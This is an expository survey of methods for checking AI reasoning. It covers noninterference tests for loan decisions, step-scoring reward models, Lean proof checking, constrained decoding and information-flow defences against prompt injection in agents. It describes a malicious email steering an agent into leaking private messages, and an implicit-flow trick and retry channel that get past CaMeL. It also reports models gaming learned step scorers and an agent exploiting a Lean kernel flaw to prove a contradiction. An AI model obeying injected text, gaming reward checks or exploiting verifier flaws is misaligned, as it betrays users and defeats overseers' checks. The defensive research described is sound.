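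Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, applies the two-copy method to neural networks. The copies share the permitted inputs but have separate protected inputs, and the network satisfies noninterference exactly when both copies always give the same output. Wurm proves that this problem is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. A pair of inputs that violates noninterference is easy to confirm once found. But no method can quickly establish, for every network, that no such pair exists unless P = NP, which is an open question.

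Engineers can still search for violations. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes PyFair, a tool that uses two copies of a network to look for pairs of inputs that differ only in a protected attribute but receive different classifications. If the search covers every path through the network, it can verify that no such pair exists. The main obstacle to verifying larger networks is how quickly the number of paths grows.

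Wurm also argues that exact noninterference is the wrong standard for a trained network. If the protected input correlates with anything in the training data, the network will fail that standard, usually by a margin too small to matter. A designer could instead require that the output not depend appreciably on the protected input. But religion could then still settle the bank's close cases, as it could if it had a low weight. Comparing final decisions is better because it catches changes in the score that alter the decision and ignores the rest. Wurm proves that checking this version is also co-NP-complete.

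### Scoring the written reasoning

A checker that scores written reasoning has more information about each run than one that scores only the answer. It can reject a response that explicitly uses religion to predict repayment. But it still scores one run at a time, so the argument about the three systems also applies to it.

In the best-of-four example, each approval might come with a paragraph about the applicant's steady income, and each refusal with one about their debts. Every paragraph could be valid and mention only permitted facts. The disparity is in how often each kind of paragraph appears for each religion, which can't be seen by reading any single paragraph.

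Monitoring the process that produces the answer can achieve more. If a program never reads the religion field, and nothing else in its input reveals the applicant's religion, religion cannot affect the decision. "Never read this field" is a trace property, like the policy on files and networks, so engineers can enforce it one run at a time. It is stricter than noninterference, because it also rules out programs that read the field and ignore it. To enforce it, engineers need control over what information reaches the decision. Researchers have used the same kind of control to prove noninterference for some agents built on language models.

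### Systems that behave randomly

A language model that samples its answers may give the same applicant different decisions on different runs. A single pair of mismatched decisions therefore doesn't show that religion affected the result, and the definition of noninterference has to compare probabilities instead. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) defines a probabilistic version. For the bank, it requires Pr(*y* | *x*, *s*) = Pr(*y* | *x*, *s*′), meaning that changing the applicant's religion from *s* to *s*′ while keeping *x* fixed doesn't change the probability of any decision *y*.

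The model in the best-of-four example fails this test because it approves one group with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.5. Counting mismatched pairs would not reveal this difference. A decision for religion A and one for religion B will differ with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if the model approved both groups with probability 0.5. A tester has to estimate each group's approval rate instead. With 100 runs per group, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so chance could easily explain a gap of 10 points.

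Someone with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes avoid sampling. If the model answers with a single token and no written reasoning, one computation for each version of the file gives the exact probability of approval. If the model reasons in writing first, that probability is a sum over every text it could have written, and there are too many to list.

Two open-ended responses can give the same advice in different words, so Demir and colleagues define invariance over the responses' conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone. Both versions of a prompt should produce approximately the same distribution of these. There is no general way to measure this distribution, so some of their training methods instead match the average scores of the two sets of responses. This is a weaker condition, since two groups could receive different advice with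 the same average score.

### What an outside observer can establish

An auditor may be able to see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code. In *Monitoring Hyperproperties*, Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues (2018) consider rules that apply to every run or every combination of runs. They prove that no finite set of observed runs can establish that a system satisfies such a rule, unless the rule is impossible to break, because a later run might violate it. The proof assumes that the auditor knows nothing about the system. An auditor who knew that the system was deterministic and had only a few possible inputs could settle the question by trying them all. A loan file that contains free text has far too many possible versions to try.

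Proving a violation is easier. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) explains that a pair of runs can be enough. But an auditor who only watches real decisions may wait a long time for a useful pair, because few applicants have identical finances. The auditor must also record the decision for every financial profile seen so far, in case a match appears. Someone who can submit test applications can create a pair immediately by copying an application and changing only the religion.

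For some rules, observation can't prove compliance or a violation. Suppose the bank requires only that, whenever it could approve an applicant of religion A, it could also approve an applicant of religion B with the same finances. An auditor who sees 100 runs for religion B end in refusal can't conclude that the rule was broken, because the next run might end in approval. Finding a match for every approval so far doesn't prove compliance either, since the next approval might not have one. Stucki and colleagues prove that many rules of this form are impossible to monitor from outside, and they propose combining observation with analysis of the program.

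It also matters whether the auditor can restart the system. Tschantz and colleagues studied how websites use visitors' data to choose adverts, where an outsider cannot return the site to an earlier state. Suppose an analysis reports interference after seeing one advert for a male profile, then a different one for a female profile. A site that ignored gender and showed those two adverts in that order would have produced the same report. They prove that any analysis that can report interference in this setting can be wrong for this reason. Under minor conditions, the same is true of any analysis that can report noninterference. A bank that tests a fixed copy of its own model can start every test from the same state, but a customer testing a service that remembers earlier requests may not be able to.

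Tschantz and colleagues propose running experiments like drug trials, with many units randomly assigned to different inputs. They prove that a system has probabilistic interference exactly when the protected input has a causal effect on the output while the other inputs stay fixed. Statistical tests can therefore provide strong evidence of interference even when certainty is impossible. They left detecting noninterference to future work.

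## Checking whether each step is valid

A checker that reads one run at a time can show that written reasoning is valid, even though it cannot show that religion makes no difference to a bank's decisions. A valid step follows from the premises and the steps before it, which are all in the same text. The hard part is building a checker that recognises valid steps. Most researchers have trained a second neural network to score steps. Mathematicians and software engineers also use small programs that accept a step only if it follows one of a fixed set of rules.

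### Scoring answers and scoring steps

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives formulas for the two rewards that developers use to train models to reason. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer *y* to a problem *x*:

*R*_outcome(*x*, *y*) = 1 if the verifier finds *y* correct, and 0 otherwise.

A process reward gives a score *r*ₜ to each step, based on the problem and the reasoning up to that step, and adds the scores for all *T* steps:

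*R*_process = *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_T.

Outcome rewards are easy to compute when there is an answer key, but a reader can't tell from a single score for a page of reasoning which step went wrong. Process rewards give more feedback, but they are harder to collect, and a model can exploit them more easily if the developer specifies them badly.

The step scores usually come from a step scorer (also called a process reward model). Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained an early one on school mathematics problems in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). Human annotators marked the first major mistake in each solution, defined as a step that stated something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Steps before the mistake got the label "correct", and the mistake and all later steps got "incorrect". The scorer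 learned to predict each step's label. For comparison, they also trained an outcome scorer, which learned to predict after each step whether the final answer would be right.

A system that compares whole solutions has to combine the step scores into one number. Suppose a scorer gives these probabilities of correctness to two three-step solutions:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
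|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.38 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Solution B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

A scores higher by the sum and the product, but B scores higher by the minimum. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product estimates the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises length, since twenty steps at 0.97 give only 0.54, whereas any extra step with a positive score raises the sum. The minimum depends only on the weakest step.

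All three rules still rank solutions. If A and B were the only candidates, best-of-N with the product would return A, even though the scorer rates its third step as more likely wrong than right. If every candidate contained a bad step, best-of-N would still return one of them. Step scores constrain the reasoning only if a single failed step disqualifies a solution. The system would then reject any solution with a step scoring below, say, 0.5, whatever its answer, and return nothing if no candidate passed. This veto discards candidates, as other filters do, but it constrains reasoning because it applies to how a solution reached its answer.

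### Where the step labels come from

Uesato and colleagues found that step labels made little difference to final answers. With an outcome scorer choosing among 96 attempts, a model trained only on whether its answers were right got 16.6% of final answers wrong, and one that imitated human-written solutions got 14.8% wrong. The difference in reasoning was larger. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% of the first model's contained at least one wrong step, compared with 3.8% for a model that a step scorer had guided during both training and selection. The size of this gap is uncertain because the human raters often disagreed. The 12.4% would fall to 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and rise to 22.8% if one was enough. Using the outcome scorer in training also lowered the rate, to 3.4%, because its predictions matched the human step labels more closely than the outcome labels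 it was trained on.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used far more step labels, about 800,000 across 75,000 solutions to harder mathematics problems. Their step scorer estimated the probability that each step was correct, and they multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. When it chose among 1,860 attempts at each problem, the chosen answer was right 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome scorer and 69.6% for a majority vote. The two scorers had different training data, but a smaller experiment with matched data also favoured step labels. Lightman and colleagues suggest that Uesato's group saw little difference in answers because it had relatively few step labels. They graded the chosen solutions only by their final answers, so their result shows that step scores help to find right answers but is weaker evidence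 about how often every step was valid.

Because human labels are expensive, many developers estimate labels automatically. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes the usual method, called Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step's score is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75.

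This score measures whether the right answer is still reachable, not whether the step is valid. A capable model may notice and correct a mistaken step, which then gets a high score. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) compared scorers on ProcessBench, which tests whether a scorer can find the first wrong step in a solution or recognize that there is none. A scorer trained on Monte Carlo labels got 28.9 out of 100, while one trained from the same base model on OpenAI's human labels got 56.5. A more recent Monte Carlo method, with a newer base model, got 61.7.

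Fan and colleagues' method needs no step labels for training. Their model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and then predicts whether the final answer is right, but it is rewarded only for the last prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions, a small model scored 85.2, ahead of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 (both about 79) but behind OpenAI's older o1-mini (87.9). The method relies on the idea that a model has to check the steps to predict the outcome well. Fan and colleagues prove a version of this claim, but their guarantee weakens if the model can predict the outcome without checking the steps, or if the validity of the steps does not determine the outcome, as when a solution reaches the right answer by invalid reasoning.

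### Training a model on step scores

A step scorer can also supply the reward when a developer trains a model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a very small model on school mathematics with a weighted mixture of rewards:

*R* = *λ* × *R*_process + (1 − *λ*) × *R*_outcome.

Here *R*_process was the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of test problems correctly with step rewards alone (*λ* = 1) and 53.8% with outcome rewards alone. With a mixture of the two (*λ* = 0.1), it answered 49.3% correctly, less than with either alone.

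Palandye and colleagues conclude that step rewards also improved the reasoning, but their measurements are less clear. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on step rewards alone were logically well formed, compared with 40% for outcome rewards alone and 60% for a mixture with *λ* = 0.9. The model trained on step rewards alone often wrote long solutions that repeated or contradicted themselves. Training rewarded each step separately, so the steps did not have to fit together. Requiring a match with a reference solution is also stricter than requiring validity, because a different but equally valid method can score badly.

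A model trained against a learned scorer can also learn to earn high scores without reasoning correctly. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using the product of the step scores as the only reward. Its accuracy on school mathematics was 31.2%, compared with 71.1% for a model trained on final answers. During training on hard problems, the step scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. The scorer used in training gave the resulting solutions an average of 0.51, but a second scorer gave them 0.03. The gap in accuracy was much smaller at 7 billion parameters, with 92.0% for training on step scores and 92.3% for training on final answers.

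VeriGate combines step scores with a final check that the developer trusts. The training method samples several solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If some answers are right and others wrong, VeriGate uses only the final check. If all the answers are wrong, the final check gives them the same score, so VeriGate uses the step scores instead. This happens often on hard problems. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about 66% of the time (0.95⁸). With VeriGate, the smaller model reached 72.1% on school mathematics and improved from 15.1% to 27.7% on a set of competition problems.

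VeriGate uses step scores to help a model find right answers, so it never penalises a right answer for bad reasoning. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes a method for code, Posterior GRPO, which instead adds a reward for reasoning quality only when the final program is correct. That suits a developer who cares about the reasoning itself, though a model can still learn to exploit the reward.

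### Valid answers with invalid reasoning

A good test of a step checker needs solutions with flawed reasoning whose answers don't reveal the flaw. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) built 1,001 such solutions in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*. They took sound solutions to mathematics problems and introduced one of four flaws into each, keeping the original answer.

| Flaw | How the researchers made it | Number |
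|---|---|---|
| Missing premise | Removed a fact from the problem, so that the solution relies on something it was never given | 258 |
| Shuffled reasoning | Put the steps in a random order | 259 |
| Missing reasoning | Deleted an essential step | 228 |
| Circular reasoning | Had a language model write a solution that merely asserts the answer | 256 |

In one example of circular reasoning, Jeff has 60 vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks. The solution states that there must be 20 trucks, by a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", because 20 is the number that meets the requirement. GPT-6 Astra gave the solution full marks and credited it with an equation it did not contain.

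Sun and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Each model solved the original problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. A grade counted as correct if it was 3 for a sound solution or anything lower for a flawed one. They also recruited 195 people in the United States, each of whom solved three problems and graded nine solutions. They tested three step scorers as well, along with Jev, a model that grades a solution as a whole. For two of the step scorers, they used a veto, rejecting a solution if any step scored below 0.5.

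| Task | Nine models | People | Step scorers and Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the problem | At least 94.7% | 80.8% | – |
| Grading valid reasoning with a valid answer | At least 90.5% | 83.1% | 79.3–89.8% |
| Grading invalid reasoning with a wrong answer | At least 97.4% | 80.3% | 69.5–93.8% |
| Grading invalid reasoning with a valid answer | 25.2–83.4% | 74.5% | 41.6–67.8% |

The models did very well on every task except the last. On that one, OpenAI's o1 scored lowest, GPT-5 graded 51.6% of these solutions correctly, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, graded 83.4% correctly. People were only 6.3 percentage points worse at this task than at solving problems. The comparison between people and models is uneven, though, because the people saw only school-level problems, while the models also graded solutions to harder ones, on which they did worse.

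Some of the models' errors may also come from disagreement about what counts as a flaw. The grading instructions listed logical leaps as errors and included a shuffled solution with a low grade. One of the six worked examples also skipped a step, but the explanation for its low grade mentioned only invented premises. On missing steps, every model did poorly and people scored close to chance. A teacher might reasonably forgive a short gap that any reader could fill, but that reasoning doesn't apply to circular solutions or invented premises.

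Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to the presence of a right answer. In their written reasoning, the models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked the flaw or justified it. Because written reasoning may not show what produced a verdict, the researchers also examined the activations of four models whose internals are public.

They first trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict whether a solution the model had just read was valid. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was about 89% accurate on solutions that the model went on to grade correctly, but worse than chance on flawed solutions that the model went on to accept. This probe might have learned to predict the model's verdict instead of validity, because the two always agreed in its training data. But a second probe, trained on misjudged solutions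 as well, was still near chance on them. In these cases the model seems to miss the flaw rather than detect it and ignore it, or at least it doesn't represent the flaw in a form that a linear probe can read.

The second experiment tested whether the answer affected a model's verdict on the reasoning. It used activation patching, which replaces some of a model's activations with those from another input. The researchers took solutions that a model had accepted despite flawed reasoning, all with the right answer, and made copies with the answer increased by one. They recorded the model's activations at the wrong answer, then inserted them while the model read the original solution. The original text was the same as before, but between 52% and 86% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The right answer had therefore helped cause the model to accept the flawed reasoning.

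The step scorers' failure is more surprising, because their training was meant to teach them to judge each step. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B detected 93.8% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but 67.8% of those with correct answers. When it missed a flaw, its lowest step score averaged above 0.8, as it did for sound solutions, so a slightly stricter veto would probably have caught few of these cases. The four judges detected between 18% and 49% of missing steps. Sun and colleagues offer two possible explanations. A scorer may give too little weight to earlier steps, so it accepts a true statement even if nothing before it supports it. Training on Monte Carlo labels may also lead scorers to overlook gaps, because the models that generate the labels can fill a gap and still reach the right answer.

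Models also judge the validity of steps inconsistently. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) had 24 models write proofs in a simple logical language that a program could check. The models often wrote faulty steps that they correctly rejected when asked about the same inferences separately.

### Proofs that a small program can check

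A formal proof avoids these problems by specifying every permitted step in advance. It starts from axioms and stated assumptions, and each later line must follow by a listed rule. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) uses the statement A → (B → A) as an example. It means that if A is true, then A is still true if B is also true. A full proof takes five lines:

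1. A (assumption)
2. B (assumption)
3. A (repeating line 1)
4. B → A (from lines 2 and 3, which ends the assumption of B)
5. A → (B → A) (from lines 1 and 4, which ends the assumption of A)

For line 4, a checker confirms that line 2 assumed B and that line 3 reached A under that assumption. It doesn't need to judge whether the argument is convincing. If someone deletes line 3, line 4 refers to a missing line, and the checker rejects the proof. It also rejects a proof that uses a line before proving it, relies on a premise outside the statement, or cites its own conclusion. These three flaws and the missing line are the four that Sun and colleagues used.

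Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, checks proofs by treating a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type. A proof of A → (B → A) is a function that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and returns the proof of A, written `fun a b => a` in Lean. Lean's kernel, which does the final checking, computes the function's type, finds that it matches the statement and accepts the proof. If the function returned `b` instead, its type would be A → (B → B), which is true but is a different statement, so the kernel would reject the proof. The kernel applies its rules directly and does not need a further premise saying that each rule may be used, the kind of premise Lewis Carroll's Tortoise demanded.

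*Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts the kernel at about 5,000 lines of code, small enough for people to audit. The software that searches for proofs is much larger, but nobody has to trust it because, as *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains, the kernel will reject any invalid proof it produces. The same applies to a proof from a language model. How the model produced the proof, even if by guessing, does not affect whether the proof is correct.

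The method now extends to research mathematics. *Resolvent Components of Completely Normal Elements and the Morgan-Mullen Conjecture* (2026) includes a machine-checked proof of a conjecture about finite fields. In November 2026, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, and the proof is available in Lean. Completely fixing the permitted steps therefore does not confine a system to easy problems.

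### What a proof checker leaves open

A critic of the Riemann proof objected that its final term proves only a trivial identity. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that the term has the type of the Riemann hypothesis, so if the kernel is sound, the hypothesis follows from the axioms the proof uses. The reply separates three questions: whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works, and whether the formal statement means what people intended.

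A checker takes its axioms as given. Lean's theory is slightly stronger than the set theory that most mathematicians accept as a foundation, and users can add axioms. The Morgan-Mullen proof takes two results from earlier papers as axioms. It also relies on 25 programs that run outside the kernel for large calculations. The kernel checked the theorems that these programs give reliable results, but readers must trust Lean's compiler to have run them correctly. The paper lists all of these dependencies.

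The kernel can also contain mistakes. According to *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026), Lean's developers fixed a flaw that someone found with the help of an OpenAI model, and later three more that OpenAI reported after adversarial testing by AI. An OpenAI agent had used one of these to prove a contradiction in two ways, and any statement follows from a contradiction. Rechecking a proof with independently written software reduces this risk, and other checkers have examined the Riemann proof.

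The gap between a formal statement and its intended meaning is harder to close. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that "the kernel only checks proofs, not statements". Suppose the bank also requires that an applicant's income cover their debt payments. An engineer might write this in Lean as `income - payments ≥ 0`, using the natural numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no negative values, so subtracting 6,000 from 5,000 gives 0. The kernel would accept every step of a proof that someone who earns $5,000 and owes $6,000 a month meets the requirement, even though they don't.

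Some tests can expose a bad translation. *FaithformBench* (2026) studies systems that translate ordinary mathematical reasoning into Lean. If a step is valid but the kernel accepts a proof that its translation is false, the translation must be wrong. The same is true if the step is invalid but its translation is provable. Passing these tests does not show that a translation is faithful, because a valid step could be translated into a different true statement. *ProofVMM* (2026) summarises the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's criteria for accepting a major Lean proof, which include matching the theorem to a trusted standard statement. Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, had one for the Riemann hypothesis. A bank has no such reference for a phrase like "able to repay", so somebody has to decide what it means.

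The kernel also does not help decide what to prove. It would accept an endless series of statements like A → (B → A), the kind of correct but useless derivation that Minsky's student could have produced. And it does not control why a system looked for one proof rather than another. In the bank's discretionary band, an applicant's religion could determine whether a model tried to prove that approval is allowed or that refusal is, without appearing in either proof.

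Most reasoning outside mathematics has no formal version, so researchers have tried to bring some of the kernel's reliability to ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses step labels from Lean to train a scorer that reads proofs written in ordinary language. These labels don't depend on whether a model can still reach the right answer, which removes one suspected cause of the failures Sun and colleagues found. But the scorer still predicts whether a step is valid rather than verifying it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that such learned judges are still opaque and can be gamed, and proposes programmed checks where a task allows them.

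### Limiting what a model can write

The checkers described so far judge text after a model has written it. Constrained decoding acts earlier, by preventing the model from choosing certain tokens. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the rule. At each position, the program sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and divides the other probabilities by their total, *Z*:

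*P*_constrained(token) = *P*(token) / *Z* if the token is allowed, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the bank's model is about to write its decision, with probability 0.5 for "approve", 0.3 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "refer", which sends the case to a manager. If the bank allows only "approve" and "refuse", *Z* is 0.8, and their probabilities rise to 0.625 and 0.375. The model is now more likely to decide correctly if the case should be approved, but it can no longer do so if the case should go to a manager.

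Nguyen and colleagues prove the general version. If the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and the right answer satisfies the constraint, constrained decoding can't make that answer less likely, and makes it more likely whenever it removes a wrong token that the model might have chosen along the way. In their experiments with open models, ruling out impossible answers improved accuracy by up to 17.4%. For example, they required the answer to a competition problem to be a whole number from 0 to 999. They conclude that differences in the prompts and requested formats caused most of the decline in reasoning that earlier studies had attributed to constrained decoding.

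Limits on reasoning carry no such guarantee. A constraint that excludes every line of reasoning leading to the right answer makes success impossible, while one that allows only good reasoning ensures it. Real constraints usually exclude some good reasoning and some bad, so the effect depends on which the model would have used. A constraint helps only if the path it enforces is itself beneficial, which a designer often can't know in advance. When the researchers forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step", accuracy generally improved, but one model's fell by 6.6% on competition problems. A fixed opening is a very mild limit, so the experiment is weak evidence about the effect of forbidding particular inferences.

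Constrained decoding works best when a program can use the text so far to recognise what is forbidden, such as badly formed code or a number outside the permitted range. A consideration such as religion is much harder to recognise, because a model can express it in many ways. If the bank blocked the word "religion", its model could still write about the applicant's church, or say that people from a certain community tend to repay. Even a perfect block would restrict only the written reasoning, and the model could still use religion in its internal computation.

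## Blocking a source of information from influencing a decision

A bank can keep religion out of its lending decisions by never giving its model applicants' religion, but many decisions depend on documents that mix permitted facts with excluded ones. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, passes the label on to anything a program computes from that data, and checks labels before the program acts. It therefore restricts reasoning by its sources, regardless of the conclusion. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s, and researchers now apply it to language models because of a security problem.

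### Data that an agent treats as an instruction

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools for tasks such as reading email or sending money. The model requests a tool call, the program runs it and adds the result to the conversation, and the model reads the conversation to choose its next step. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. Anyone can email the user, and if an email contains an instruction to send private messages elsewhere, the model may follow it, because the user's request and the email both reach the model as text. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

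Developers can train models to resist such text, or use a second model to detect it, but neither method is guaranteed to work. Information-flow control restricts how text can be used based on where it came from, regardless of what it says. The system may use facts from the email in the summary, but it must exclude the email when deciding whether to send anything.

### Labels and checks

In the simplest version, each value has an integrity label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, public or secret. When a program computes a value from several others, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. This operation is called a join and written ⊔:

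T ⊔ U = U, and public ⊔ secret = secret.

A confidentiality label can also list the people who may read a value. If Amy, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a text that draws on both.

A language model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its input, since nobody can reliably tell which parts the model used. Before each tool call, the program checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. An action with serious consequences, such as a payment, must come from trusted data only. A message can be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents.

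In the email example, the user's request is trusted and the emails are not. Once the model has read them, the conversation has the label T ⊔ U = U, and so does the model's request to send a message. If the policy requires that request to be trusted, the program refuses it, whatever the emails contain. The program would also refuse to send a summary of harmless emails, so a usable agent needs a way to keep some of its decisions trusted.

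### A branch that did not run

Tracking labels correctly is harder than it looks. In this small program, *r* is a protected value that is true if an applicant belongs to a certain religion:

```
a = True
b = True
if r: a = False
if a: b = False
```

Suppose a tracker labels a variable as protected whenever the program changes it inside a branch that depends on a protected value.

| Value of r | a after the third line | b at the end | Label on b |
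|---|---|---|---|
| True | False, protected | True | None |
| False | True, no label | False | None |

The final value of *b* always equals *r*, but *b* never gets a label. When *r* is true, the program skips the last assignment, so the tracker has no change to label. Garby, Gordon and Sands found in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that this pattern, first described in 1974, gets past CaMeL, a leading defence against prompt injection.

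The standard fix is to stop the program whenever a branch that depends on a protected value would change an unprotected variable. The program above would then stop at the third line if *r* is true and finish if *r* is false. Someone who can see whether it finished still learns *r*, but each run reveals only one bit (one yes-or-no answer), which is tolerable if the number of runs is limited. But CaMeL retries failed programs from a loop that its tracker does not cover, and Garby and colleagues point out that a program could use the retries to reveal a whole secret, one bit at a time.

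### One model plans and another reads

In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot call tools. The program stores documents and the quarantined model's answers in variables, and shows the planner only the variables' names.

To summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, such an agent would take these steps:

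1. The planner requests the emails, and the program stores them as E.
2. The planner asks for a summary of E. The quarantined model writes one, and the program stores it as S.
3. The planner tells the program to send S to the colleague.

No email influenced the planner, so its decision to send a message is trusted even though the summary, S, is not. A malicious email could still spoil the summary, but it could not add another action or change the recipient.

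The division protects the choice of tools better than it protects the values the agent passes to them. If the recipient's address comes from a document, a manipulated document can supply the wrong address, so the agent still needs labels on its data. The agent also does poorly on tasks where the next step depends on a document's contents, such as creating a calendar event only if an email contains a meeting request.

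### CaMeL, FIDES and LLMbda

Google DeepMind's CaMeL combines the two-model design with labels. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a complete plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it. Every value has a record of its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a short Python function, the tool's policy, checks these records and allows or denies the call. These policies can express detailed rules, but *SPA* (2026) points out that the system's security then depends on people writing every tool's policy correctly and completely.

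FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner choose one tool call at a time. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the conversation's label more restrictive. The planner can open the variable, but the conversation then takes on the variable's label, and the program may refuse later actions. Instead, the planner can get the quarantined model's yes-or-no answer, which a policy may accept because a single bit can hardly contain an instruction. This makes the calendar task possible.

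Costa and colleagues prove that their tracking method can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that if the agent follows a given sequence of steps, changing secret data cannot change what those steps write to public places. The property does not cover what someone could infer from the choice of steps. Full noninterference would cover this, but Costa and colleagues judged it "too restrictive" because it would essentially prevent an agent from taking any publicly visible action after reading something secret.

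That omission would be serious for the bank, because an agent could read an applicant's religion and then call the approval tool instead of the refusal tool. The choice would depend on the applicant's religion even if neither call contained the word "religion".

LLMbda, by Garby and colleagues, is a small programming language for writing agents. CaMeL and FIDES build the two-model division into their designs. In LLMbda, the programmer creates it with commands that copy a conversation, clear the copy and question a model there. The conversation has its own label, and any code the model writes in it runs under that label.

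| | CaMeL | FIDES | LLMbda |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the planner produces | A complete plan in restricted Python | One tool call at a time | Either, as the programmer chooses |
| What separates the two models | The fixed design | The fixed design | Commands in the program |
| Formal guarantee | None | Explicit secrecy | A form of noninterference |

### What the LLMbda theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns an observer who can see values only up to a certain label, *m*. Two starting points, each consisting of a conversation *C* and a program *e*, are indistinguishable at *m* (written ∼ₘ) if they differ only in values that this observer cannot see. For every *m*, Garby and colleagues prove that:

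if *C*₀ ∼ₘ *C*₁ and *e*₀ ∼ₘ *e*₁, then ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₀, *e*₀⟧ₘ ⌣ ⟦*pc* ⊢ *C*₁, *e*₁⟧ₘ.

Here *pc* is the label of the branch the program is in, and the double brackets stand for the probability of each result the observer might see. The symbol ⌣ means "compatible". Two sets of probabilities, *μ* and *ν*, are compatible if some third set, *ω*, adds up to no more than 1 and is at least as large as both for every result.

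Suppose an agent approves applicants of religion A with probability 0.6 and refuses them with probability 0.4. The table compares this with two ways the agent might treat applicants of religion B who have the same finances. The smallest possible *ω* assigns each result the larger of its two probabilities.

| Religion B | Approve | Refuse | No result | Sum of the larger probabilities | Compatible with A? |
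|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | No |
| Second case | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1 | Yes |

The full name of the property is termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference, and both qualifiers weaken the guarantee. "Probabilistic" means that it applies to the probability of each result, not to individual runs, so two applicants with the same finances may still get different decisions by chance. The proof also assumes that the language model has a fixed set of output probabilities for each conversation, which would not be true of a commercial service that remembered earlier requests.

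"Termination-insensitive" means that a protected value may affect whether the program produces a result at all. A program that stops at a failed label check counts as producing none. If both versions always finish, compatibility requires them to produce each result with the same probability. Otherwise, the statistical distance between their result probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences) cannot exceed their average probability of not finishing. In the second case above, the distance and the average are both 0.05.

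This concession is small only if the program rarely fails. A program that approved every applicant of religion A and never finished for applicants of religion B would satisfy the theorem. If the bank treated a missing decision as a refusal, religion would determine every outcome. The bank would need to monitor how often its system fails to reach a decision and which applicants are affected.

The proof uses a second version of the program that skips any computation once its label rises above what the observer can see, leaving a blank in its place. This version never processes the hidden values, so it gives the same probabilities from both starting points. Skipping computations never makes a program less likely to finish, so these probabilities are at least as large as the original program's and can serve as the *ω* that compatibility requires.

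Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean. It covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running, and it applies to the interpreter that actually calls the model.

### Results on simulated banking tasks

Garby and colleagues used LLMbda to build an agent called Randori and tested it on the banking section of AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks and prompt-injection attacks. Randori's planner first tests its plan on an artificial copy of the bank account, so it can correct mistakes without reading untrusted data. Reading that data would make every later version of the plan untrusted.

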